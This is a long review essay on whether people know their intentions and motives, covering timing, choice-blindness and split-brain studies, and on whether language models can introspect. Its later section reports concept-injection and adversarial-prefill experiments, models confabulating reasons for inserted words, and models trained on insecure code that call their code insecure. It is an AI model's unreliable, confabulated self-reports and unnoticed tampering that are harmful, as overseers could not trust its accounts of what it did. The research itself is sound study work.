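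The researchers could now remove one link at a time. In some blocks of trials, the computer recognised his attempt but left his hand still. In others, it closed his hand when he had not tried to. Over 12 sessions, they found the following average times, measured from when the hand closed or would have closed:

| What happened | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
|---|---|---|
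| He tried, and his hand closed | 597 ms before | 526 ms before |
| He tried, and his hand stayed still | 796 ms before | – |
| His hand closed without his trying | – | 355 ms before |

The man reported intentions even when no movement followed, so he did not need to see his hand close to know that he had meant to close it. But when it did close, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds later, nearer to the movement. So this one participant had an intention that did not depend on the movement, but the movement influenced his later reconstruction of when he had it.

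Noel and colleagues also compared his reports with the activity of cells in his motor cortex. When he tried to move and his hand stayed still, the cells' average activity began to rise at about the reported time of his intention (14 milliseconds after it, give or take about 120). The computer could distinguish intended from unintended movements much earlier, about 1.1 seconds before the hand closed. So his brain contained information about the coming movement well before the reported time of his intention.

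This result calls for caution because it comes from one man with years of practice at controlling a computer with his brain, and he judged even his movements to have happened almost half a second earlier than they did. The tone sounded even when his hand stayed still, so he still had one later event to help him judge when he had intended to move. More importantly, he knew that his task was to try to squeeze the ball. He could have inferred from the instructions that he had intended to do so, and needed to consult his experience only for the time.

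The timing experiments favour a mixture of detection and reconstruction over either alone. Brain signals carry information about a movement before it happens, and people can often answer questions about the movement before they make it. But their reports of when an intention occurred also depend on later events. The evidence is strongest that people reconstruct the time of an intention, and weakest that they detect which *type* of state they are in. None of these experiments required anyone to distinguish an intention from a wish to do the same thing.

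### From a finger to a trip

Most of these experiments measure an urge to make a small movement within the next second or so. It is not obvious that such an urge is an intention. Libet's students reported urges that they did not act on, and distinguished these from the urges that led to a movement, so having an urge did not settle whether they would move.

*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the students had consciously decided to flex their fingers before any readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. In Pacherie's terms, they formed a distal intention when they agreed to the experiment, and Libet asked about the last step in carrying it out. The review *Volition and the Brain* also notes that lifting a finger is a trivial action without consequences, so the students had no reasons to weigh in choosing when to move and no plans that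 depended on it.

Suppose a woman decides in January to visit Lisbon in April. She books a flight, turns down a wedding on the same weekend and starts learning Portuguese. For most of those three months she is asleep, at work or thinking about something else, and she may never feel an urge to go. The readiness potential, a slow shift in voltage, doesn't last from January to April, so something else must keep her plan in place. Any detector that registers this must respond to a state that is mostly inactive.

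The finger experiments give her a reason to distrust her memory of exactly when she decided, especially if she has booked the flight since. A delay in awareness would hardly matter, because if she became aware of her decision 350 milliseconds after her brain had made it, she would still know about it three months before the flight. Her difficulty would be telling whether she had decided to go or had only enjoyed imagining it. To study that, experimenters would have to ask people about plans and daydreams with the same content and then see which ones they acted on.

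## Do people know the motives they act on?

The woman who is flying to Lisbon in April may say that she wants to see the old trams, when she really decided to go because a rival at work had just been there. She could also be wrong about what she has caused. If her sister comes too, she may think she persuaded her, when the sister had already booked. Psychologists have produced striking errors of both kinds. But an experiment about why people chose something, or about whether they caused something, may show very little about whether they know what they intend, though writers often cite the two kinds of error together as evidence that people don't know their own minds.

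### Stockings, detergent and a messy crib

The best-known evidence concerns people's judgments and choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind them. In one experiment, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewer asked.

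In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but for some words, far more students claimed an influence than the pairs could have affected.

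Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging which causes seem plausible. They tested this with 152 students, who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so those who had read it could have been guessing in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation.

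None of these experiments suggests that people don't know what they intend. A shopper who picked the right-hand pair knew which pair she had picked, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves list "emotions, evaluations, and plans" among the things a person knows better than an observer does. They also admit choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the results can't show how often people mistake their reasons in everyday life. But Nisbett and Wilson were no better at predicting what would influence people than people were at reporting it, which makes the errors look less like a result of that choice.

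### What could the shoppers have known?

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of a verbal report depends on what people attended to and when someone asks them. People who think aloud during a task can report the information they are using because it is still in short-term memory. If someone later asks them why they did something, they may have no relevant memory to consult, so they may give a plausible theory instead. On this account, a shopper could report that she had felt the fabric of each pair, but she had no reason to notice that position affected her choice.

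A shopper probably could not have noticed that position affected her choice. The effect appeared only when the researchers compared many shoppers, some of whom chose a pair further to the left. A woman who chose the right-hand pair might have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. To know that position had made the difference, she would have needed to know what she would have chosen from a different arrangement, and she saw only one.

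Ben Newell and David Shanks, who reviewed the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions in 2014, added that the researchers may have asked about the wrong cause. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last. She judged by quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked, so she is partly right to deny that position influenced her choice. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers wait to choose until they have looked around. Still, if the shopper said that the last pair was softer, she would be wrong about the stockings, and her stated reason would not explain why she preferred them.

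*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers have confused introspecting a decision with knowing what caused it. A person could be aware of comparing two pairs and choosing one without being aware of everything that led her to choose it. This distinction seems right, and it protects the claim that people know what they have decided. But a motive is supposed to be part of what led to the decision, so people may still not know their motives.

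### Comparing what people say with how they choose

To find out whether people know why they make a choice, researchers need an independent measure of what influenced them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues obtained one by asking people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table listed nine features of each home, such as its size and kitchen quality. Afterwards, people said how much weight they had given each feature.

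The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Their values to her are

A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.395

B: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.405

so she should narrowly prefer B. If her weight for the kitchen were only 0.10, A would win by 0.385 to 0.315. A single choice therefore says a little about her weights, and 100 choices allow a computer to estimate them fairly well. The researchers also allowed for people who used shortcuts, such as choosing by a single feature.

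The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in a study of homes, 0.86 in another study and 0.57 in a third, about films. Many people had chosen by one feature and only had to name it, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was 0.44.

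These results alone don't show introspection, since people could have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered. So Morris and colleagues recruited observers, showed each one all of one person's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they identified that person's weights. This is close to the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The people who had made the choices did better, even though nobody paid them for accuracy. Their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

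This is good evidence that people know something about their reasons that others cannot infer from their behaviour. It is less clear how they know. The woman might have said to herself "too small" as she rejected a home, and an interpretive theorist would expect her to use such remarks as evidence. Or she might already have known that she hates small kitchens. Morris and colleagues think this second explanation is unlikely, partly because people with more experience of renting homes were no more accurate about their weights.

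The task may also have made people's reasons unusually easy to know, because the features were in a table and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. In the stockings study, by contrast, position was not listed as a feature. Even so, only 35% to 47% of people correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

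Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) ran a study closer to the stockings study. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, they gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 well-known biases and asked whether each bias had influenced them. One was the halo effect, in which liking a person makes their other qualities seem better. Across the tasks, the correlations between reported and actual influence were between 0.3 and 0.45, so people had some awareness of influences that they supposedly could not detect. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation, so many reports could still be mistaken. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people could introspect successfully even on three biases in perception.

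### Patients who explained what they had not chosen to do

Split-brain patients have made dramatic mistakes about their own reasons for acting. Surgeons had treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the main connections between the two halves of the brain. Their left hemisphere speaks and controls the right hand, while their right hemisphere controls the left hand. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga could therefore show something to the right hemisphere alone, and when he asked patients to explain what they did in response, the left hemisphere answered.

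Roche describes a patient, P.S., whose left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. Asked to pick matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When Gazzaniga asked why, P.S. replied that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it could not have known why his left hand chose the shovel. In another test, Gazzaniga flashed the command "laugh" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient laughed and explained that the researchers had a funny way of making a living.

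In these two cases, the patients were wrong about why they acted. In a third, the patient was apparently also wrong about part of what he had intended. Peters describes Joe, who got up and walked out of the testing van after the word "walk!" was shown to his right hemisphere. He said he was going to the house to get a Coke. This answer gives a reason for walking, but it also ascribes an intention to him, and there is no sign that he had this intention when he stood up, though he knew that he was leaving the van. If he had then gone to the house and opened the fridge, he would have formed the intention as a result of giving the explanation.

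Carruthers uses split-brain patients to argue that people cannot tell from within whether they are interpreting themselves. But surgery had cut the patients' speaking hemisphere off from the instruction they acted on, so a detector of intentions in that hemisphere could hardly have registered the intention to follow it. We would expect the patients' mistakes whether people normally interpret themselves or do so only when they lack better information.

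### Choice blindness

People with intact brains can also explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, the 120 students noticed only 13% of the switches at once and later mentioned suspicions about another 10% or so. In most of the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier.

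The researchers called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. It bears mainly on whether people know why they chose, because the students' reasons for choosing the face they were holding cannot be their reasons for choosing the other one. It also bears on whether people remember what they chose. It does not show that the students didn't know what they were choosing at the time. Each of them pointed to a face, and the researchers used that gesture to tell which photograph to switch.

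Some of the students may have noticed the trick and kept quiet. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this objection in 2006, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested it on 64 people by measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first of two experiments, people chose the more beautiful of two photographs and had to explain their choice, but the computer sometimes switched the photographs and showed them the one they had rejected. Their pupils widened more after a switch, whether or not they mentioned it. After the experimenters revealed the trick, people also identified some switches they had not reported at the time.

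The paper calls this conclusive evidence that people detected the switches, which seems too strong. A brain can react to something unexpected without the person consciously noticing it. A person who learns that some pictures were switched may also work out afterwards which ones. The first experiment had usable pupil data on unreported switches from only 11 people. Still, the results make it risky to assume that everyone who didn't report a switch failed to notice it.

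The rate of detection also varies a great deal with the setting. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have felt freer to complain, or been less ready to assume that their own memory was at fault. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013), a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had made some of their choices, and they then detected 80% of the switches. The interview may have given them access to the decision, or just fixed the chosen face in their memory. Either way, they could have known what they had chosen if they had attended to it.

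People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they seemed to have reached it by the wrong movement. They apparently used what their hand had done to judge whether they had chosen that face. This fits the timing experiments, in which people used a movement to work out when they had intended it.

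### Who stopped the cursor?

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley designed a study in 1999, usually called "I Spy", to find out when people think they have caused something. As Roche describes it, a participant and an accomplice, who was secretly working for the experimenters, together used a computer mouse to move a cursor over pictures of small objects. Both wore headphones, and every so often music signaled them to stop the cursor. The participant also heard a word, such as the name of one of the objects. On some trials, the experimenters told the accomplice to force the cursor to stop on the object the participant had just heard named.

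Participants tended to say they had intended these forced stops, especially when the word came shortly before the stop rather than long before. They were unwilling to claim the intention if the word came a second after the stop. The words do not seem to have given people real intentions, because when the accomplice let them stop the cursor freely, hearing an object's name did not make them more likely to stop on it. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they have caused an event when a thought about it comes just before it and no other cause is obvious.

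This experiment mainly concerns whether people know what they caused. It covers their intentions only as they judged them afterwards, because nobody asked them before the stop whether they intended to land on a swan. Their answers were also less definite than summaries often suggest. People rated each stop on a scale from having *allowed* it to having *intended* it, and the average for forced stops was close to the middle. That is understandable, since their hand was on the mouse and they knew that another person was moving it.

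The mistake also depends on a situation that is rare outside a laboratory. If a woman thinks of a light switch, her hand goes to it and the light comes on, she is nearly always right that she intended to turn on the light. The study shows that people use the match between a thought and an event as evidence of intention, and that a hidden partner can exploit this. But the design removed most other evidence, so the study does not show that people normally have none.

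### Motives that last for years

All of these experiments concern choices that took seconds. A motive can also be a lasting concern, such as a need to achieve things, to have influence over others or to be close to people. The psychologist David McClelland argued that people have two sets of such motives, which he called implicit and self-attributed in a 1989 paper with Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger. To measure self-attributed motives, researchers ask people to rate statements such as "I work hard to do things well". To measure implicit motives, they ask people to write stories about ambiguous pictures, then count themes such as achievement. A story about an engineer who longs to build a better engine than anyone before him would score for achievement.

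People's descriptions of their motives hardly correlate with the motives measured from their stories. In a 1992 review of research on achievement, William Spangler found an average correlation of about 0.09. Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss found an average of about 0.13 in a 2014 meta-analysis that also covered power and affiliation. A correlation of 0.13 means that what people say about a motive accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the story measure.

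McClelland thought both measures were valid but predicted different things. In his view, implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, such as whether they keep seeking out challenging work, while self-attributed motives predict what they choose when a situation makes the motive obvious. A man who says he values achievement may sign up for a difficult course because it fits how he sees himself, and then find that he never wants to study.

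Critics doubt that the stories measure motives well enough to support this. A person who writes about achievement in response to one picture often doesn't do so for the next, so the scores can look unreliable. Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. If the stories had a reliability of 0.3 and the questionnaire 0.8, the highest correlation one could expect would be √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.49. An observed correlation of 0.13 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.27. That is still weak, so unreliability alone probably does not explain the low correlation.

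John Atkinson, who had worked with McClelland, replied that we should expect inconsistency between stories, because expressing a motive in one story may satisfy it for a while, as a meal reduces hunger. This may be true, but it would make the measure harder to test, since both consistent and inconsistent stories could support it. Other researchers have suggested that questionnaires and stories often measure different things. A questionnaire may cover ambition in general, while the stories are scored for a wish to do a task well. Todd Thrash and colleagues found in 2007 that the two measures agreed better when the questionnaire covered the same content as the stories.

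The low correlation therefore gives some reason to doubt that people know what motivates them over the years, but it doesn't measure precisely how little they know. It is even weaker evidence that people don't know their intentions, because a need for closeness, like a long-term goal, need not settle any particular choice. Even if the woman's stories were full of friendship and her questionnaire showed little interest in it, she could still know that she intends to fly to Lisbon in April.

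### From a mistaken reason to a mistaken intention

A mistake about a reason is also a mistake about an intention if the reason is an aim, but not if it is only an influence. The position of the stockings influenced the shoppers, but none of them was aiming at the right-hand side of the table, so a shopper could be unaware of this influence and still know everything she intended. Getting a Coke, however, was supposed to be Joe's aim. People who are wrong about what they are trying to achieve are wrong about one of their intentions, even if they are right about the immediate action.

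So the evidence casts more doubt on people's knowledge of their further aims than on their knowledge of their next step. Even the evidence about further aims comes mostly from patients whose speaking hemisphere lacked the relevant information, or from people judging an event afterwards that someone else had secretly arranged. It shows that people can ascribe intentions to themselves by interpretation without noticing. As Roche argued, this ability could also hide the failure of a mechanism for detecting intentions. But showing that people *always* learn their intentions by interpretation would require evidence that true reports have the same source as false ones. The studies of stated weights don't settle this, because people could do better than observers either by detecting their reasons or by interpreting private evidence.

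A better test would ask people about their aims in advance and then change the circumstances. Suppose the woman says in February that she is going to Lisbon for the trams. In March she learns that the trams will not be running that week, but she keeps her ticket. Then she hears that her rival went to Porto, not Lisbon, and she changes her flight to Porto the same afternoon. Her February explanation was probably wrong. But she had booked the flight, turned down a wedding and started learning Portuguese, so she did intend to go to Lisbon and was right to say so. She just could not have said what would make her change her mind.

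## Can a language model tell what it meant to say?

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, change some of them, and run the same conversation again word for word. If the model then gives a different account of what it meant to say, the account must depend on something they changed. Nobody can replace the woman's plan to visit Lisbon with a plan to visit Porto, leave the rest of her brain alone and ask her again where she is going, but changing the numbers inside a model comes close to that.

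A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for it, called activations. The model uses these to calculate a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the process repeats with the new token added. The model can also use the results it has stored for all the earlier tokens.

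Since the conversation is only text, someone else can write the beginning of the model's answer, and the model will carry on from there. These inserted words, which researchers call a prefill, are useful for testing self-knowledge because the experimenter knows the model did not choose them.

### Disowning a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. A model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and had to say immediately what word came to mind. Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" as the model's answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

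A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have said, and finding that "bread" is unlikely. In the same way, a woman might decide that she could not have written an unsigned letter because it doesn't sound like her. Or the model could check its activations from just before the answer, which may still represent the word it was about to produce.

To find out whether models do this, Lindsey used concept injection, which means adding a concept's pattern to a model's activations. He found the pattern for bread by recording the model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for 100 other words. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose a layer had only three, which were (5, 2, 7) for bread and (4, 2, 3) on average for the other words. The pattern would be (1, 0, 4), and injecting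 it at a strength of 2 would add (2, 0, 8) to the layer's activations.

He then reran the conversation and injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading about the painting. The text was the same, and "bread" was still a prefill, but the model was now more likely to say that it had meant the word. Lindsey tried this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The injection significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 said it had not meant the word, but only when made in a certain range of layers, and it worked best just past the model's midpoint. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

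As a control, Lindsey injected the pattern for an unrelated word to check whether any disturbance would make a model accept the prefill. He counted only the reduction beyond what this control, or no injection, produced. Injecting "bread" after the prefill, while the model was processing his question about it, had no similar effect.

When a model claimed it had meant to say an inserted word, it also made up a reason, much as the split-brain patient P.S. did to explain why he had chosen a shovel. When the word was "bread", the model called its explanation bizarre and took back the claim.

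The experiment is good evidence that a model's answer can depend on its earlier activations as well as on the text. It is less clear that these activations represent an intention. The injection may have made the sentence seem connected with bread, so that "bread" became a likely response when the model processed the sentence again. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but that would not rule this out. Someone standing near a bakery can copy a sentence about a painting and still think of bread when she reads it. The task also required the model to say whatever came to mind, so it did not need to distinguish thinking of a word from intending to say it, just as the typists did not when they had to type every animal they thought of.

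Without injections, models are unreliable at recognising prefills. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged only 9% to 35% of inserted answers that opposed its preferences, though it raised no false alarms. They also found that it relied mainly on mismatches in style, which suggests that it was inferring from clues. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten other models, which claimed an average of 25.3% of the inserted responses as intended. The models' answers changed when they were asked about tampering instead.

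### Swapping a stored topic

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a plan about the topic of a whole answer, rather than a single word, in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of questions in eight areas, such as food, sport and chemical elements. One question in each pair left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other set the topic, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

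G. and Lindsey asked each open question 50 times. In all eight areas, the model returned to the same topic much more often than its base version, which had not been trained to be an assistant. They conclude that the model settles on a topic before its first word. But repetition alone doesn't show when it settles, because the model could arrive at the same topic every time and still settle on it only partway through its answer.

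In a more informative test, they next inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" after each question and measured the model's uncertainty about the tokens that followed. They measured it as entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.06. In every area, the model was more uncertain when the opening followed the open question than when it followed the question about haggis, as if the opening had interrupted something. The vagueness of the open question does not explain this result, because the base version showed the reverse pattern.

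They then tested whether the model could report this by asking it to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

1. The model reads the open question and stores results for each token of it.
2. It answers about a food of its own choice, such as pizza.
3. The researchers replace the stored results for the open question with those for the haggis question. The visible text stays the same.
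4. The model gives its verdict on whether its answer began with a prefill.

Without the swap, the model correctly reported no prefill. With the swap, it reported one, even though it had written the whole answer. G. and Lindsey produced this false report in all eight areas, but they had to choose when to make the swap. Swapping from the first token of the answer worked in only five.

The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake, making the model fail to report a real prefill. In five areas, the model initially reported short prefills with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in the results for the question that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

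The verdict therefore depends on what the model stored while reading the question. G. and Lindsey interpret this stored information as the model's intended topic. But the swap replaces the model's record of the question as well as any plan it had made. If that record is now of a request to describe haggis, an answer about pizza will look wrong even if the model never planned a topic. This explains the false alarms without a stored plan. It doesn't explain why the model reported the haggis prefill before any swap, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". The model may have compared haggis with its planned topic, or judged that it would probably not have chosen haggis. A cleaner test would use two open questions that lead the model to different foods without naming either.

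The same paper describes a less explicit way that models recognise their own text. Each of five models was less uncertain when it read its own responses than when it read the other models' responses to the same questions. An internal signal of how surprising the latest token was seems to explain part of this difference. G. and Lindsey found that the model did not use this signal when asked about a prefill. The verdict did not change when they kept only the part of the swap's effect that involved surprise and uncertainty, but it flipped completely when they kept only the rest. The swap also worked when they made it just before the verdict, so the model seems to run the check only when it needs an answer. A model can therefore react to text as unfamiliar without using that reaction in its report, much as people's pupils widened at switched photographs that they did not mention.

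### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lindsey also told models that he would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own words.

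In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that success on this task does not establish introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues separated the two with "gaslight" trials, in which they told the model in text that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often reported gaslight trials as injections too. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

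They also require the model to represent its own state *as* a state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large, and it might be very accurate without monitoring anything in this sense. Such a rule would come close to satisfying the simple account that Roche found in Armstrong, on which a mental state just causes the belief that one is in it. Singh and colleagues are criticising claims for a dedicated inner monitor like the one Nichols and Stich proposed, and they accept that an interpretive account is easier to satisfy.

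In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked whether models that notice an injection know what was injected. They injected 821 concepts into two large models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, and correct ones often came later. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who make up reasons for their choices.

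Some of the detections may not be real either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes to the original question more often than that, so the authors think some detection remains, but the reported rates probably overstate it.

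These objections are weaker against the prefill experiment. A general sense that something was odd should not make a model *accept* "bread" as its own word. The pattern for an unrelated word also did not have the same effect as the pattern for "bread", so the model's answer depended on the content of the injection. In Roche's terms, the experiment is evidence that a model can use the content of an earlier state, but it provides almost no evidence about the typing task.

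### From an internal change to a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how injecting a concept into a model affects its answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?", mainly in Gemma3-27B. The study found that some components produce the answer "No" by default. An injection activates other components that suppress these, allowing a "Yes". Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate components in later layers. The base version of the model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse responses, although nobody had trained it to detect injections.

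Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that did not require another model to judge the answers. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token they had altered, if any. Three smaller models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, where random guessing among the ten would give 10%. One group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and another affected which token it named. When they gave the two groups signals from injections at different tokens, the model usually named the token indicated by the second group's signal. They reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, if the report depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of it into words.

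However, the task may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences in a similar way and trained a simple classifier to find it from the activations. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Injections left detectable traces even in networks with random, untrained weights. A system can therefore contain information about its state without being able to report it, and a model that learns to report such an obvious trace need not have access to much else.

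A model's report may also be accurate without being based on the signal it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to report their internal signals. They found that ordinary training led to what they call causal bypass, in which a report relies on something that merely correlates with the signal, as when someone concludes that John is married because he wears a ring. Training the models on values that the researchers had deliberately changed reduced the problem, because the signal then no longer matched its usual correlates.

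### Is a stored topic an intention?

If Llama has stored a topic, the topic plays part of the role of an intention, because it would settle what the answer is about and help produce it. G. and Lindsey also mention earlier research in which Claude chose the last word of a line of verse before writing the words leading up to it. This is closer to planning as Bratman describes it, if Claude chose the earlier words to reach the last one.

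But intentions in Bratman's sense also resist reconsideration and have to fit with a person's other plans. G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain the model became when a prefill took it off its topic, not whether it tried to return. It is also unclear whether the topic is settled at all. What the model stores while reading a question depends only on the text up to that point, so it is the same every time the model reads the same question. If the model answers a question 50 times and writes about pizza in 45 answers and sushi in five, the difference comes from the random choice of tokens. "Settled" seems a fair description when the model nearly always picks the same topic, but otherwise what it has stored is more like a leaning.

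Lindsey uses "intention" for something smaller, the model's prediction of its own next token. The model makes such predictions throughout the text it reads, including the user's messages. When it predicts the user's next word, it can only be right or wrong, like the detective following the shopper. When it predicts the next word of its own answer, the program uses that prediction to choose the word, which makes the same kind of calculation something like an intention rather than just a forecast.

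This would make the typing task unusually easy for a model, because the text marks whose turn it is. A model that could report the content of a prediction could tell from the text whether to call it an intention. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes training models to give reports of this kind, including what they predicted was most likely to come next at a particular token. The paper leaves open whether models introspect and treats these reports as a separate ability, which researchers can check against the model's calculations.

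### Detection, inference or both?

A model that compares its answer with something it stored earlier retrieves the stored information, which an outsider reading the conversation could not do, and then draws a conclusion from the comparison. If the stored information is really a plan, the model has a kind of access that Carruthers thinks people lack. If it is only a record of the question or an association with bread, the model is interpreting private evidence, as Carruthers thinks people do.

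The comparison doesn't identify the type of state in either case. It presupposes that the stored item is what the model was trying to produce, just as the comparator that checks an arm movement presupposes the movement's goal. And because these experiments concern words already in the conversation, they don't show that a model knows what it will say before it says it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a way to test for knowledge of type. He told models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Opus 4.1 represented the word internally as it wrote, but the representation had faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output. An experimenter could tell a model to think about aquariums but plan to say "violin", insert "aquariums" as its answer, and ask whether it had meant to say that. If the model said yes, it would be confusing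 a thought with a plan, but if it said no, it might either have told them apart or have remembered its instructions. The experimenter could decide between these explanations by swapping the internal patterns for the two words, leaving the instructions unchanged, and seeing whether the answer changed.

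## Can a language model report the goals it was trained to have?

A topic that Llama stores while reading a question affects one answer. Training can also give a model tendencies that last across conversations, such as favouring cheap flights or writing careless code. These resemble a person's long-term goals and motives more than her intentions, because a model can have them without having settled on any particular action.

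A tendency learned in training should be harder to report than a plan for the next answer. The plan would be in the activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes, whereas the tendency is in the weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model works. The model cannot look up its weights, so it can report a tendency only through its effects on the activations, which may not appear until a relevant subject comes up. For example, a preference for quiet washing machines may have no effect on the activations during a conversation about poetry. Even a question about washing machines may not help the model report the preference, because describing a preference is a different task from choosing a machine.

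Some models can still describe their tendencies. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws, but the training data never described the code as flawed. The models later gave answers such as "The code I write is insecure". These answers were true, but they may not have depended on how the models wrote code. Training could have changed the models' coding and their self-descriptions separately, which would be another case of causal bypass.

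In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues made the right answer harder to guess. They trained models to make choices for fictional characters with randomly chosen preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might prefer a noisy washing machine to a quiet one, contrary to common sense. The models could often report the preferences behind their choices, and training them to do so made their reports more accurate.

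### Learning to choose before learning to report

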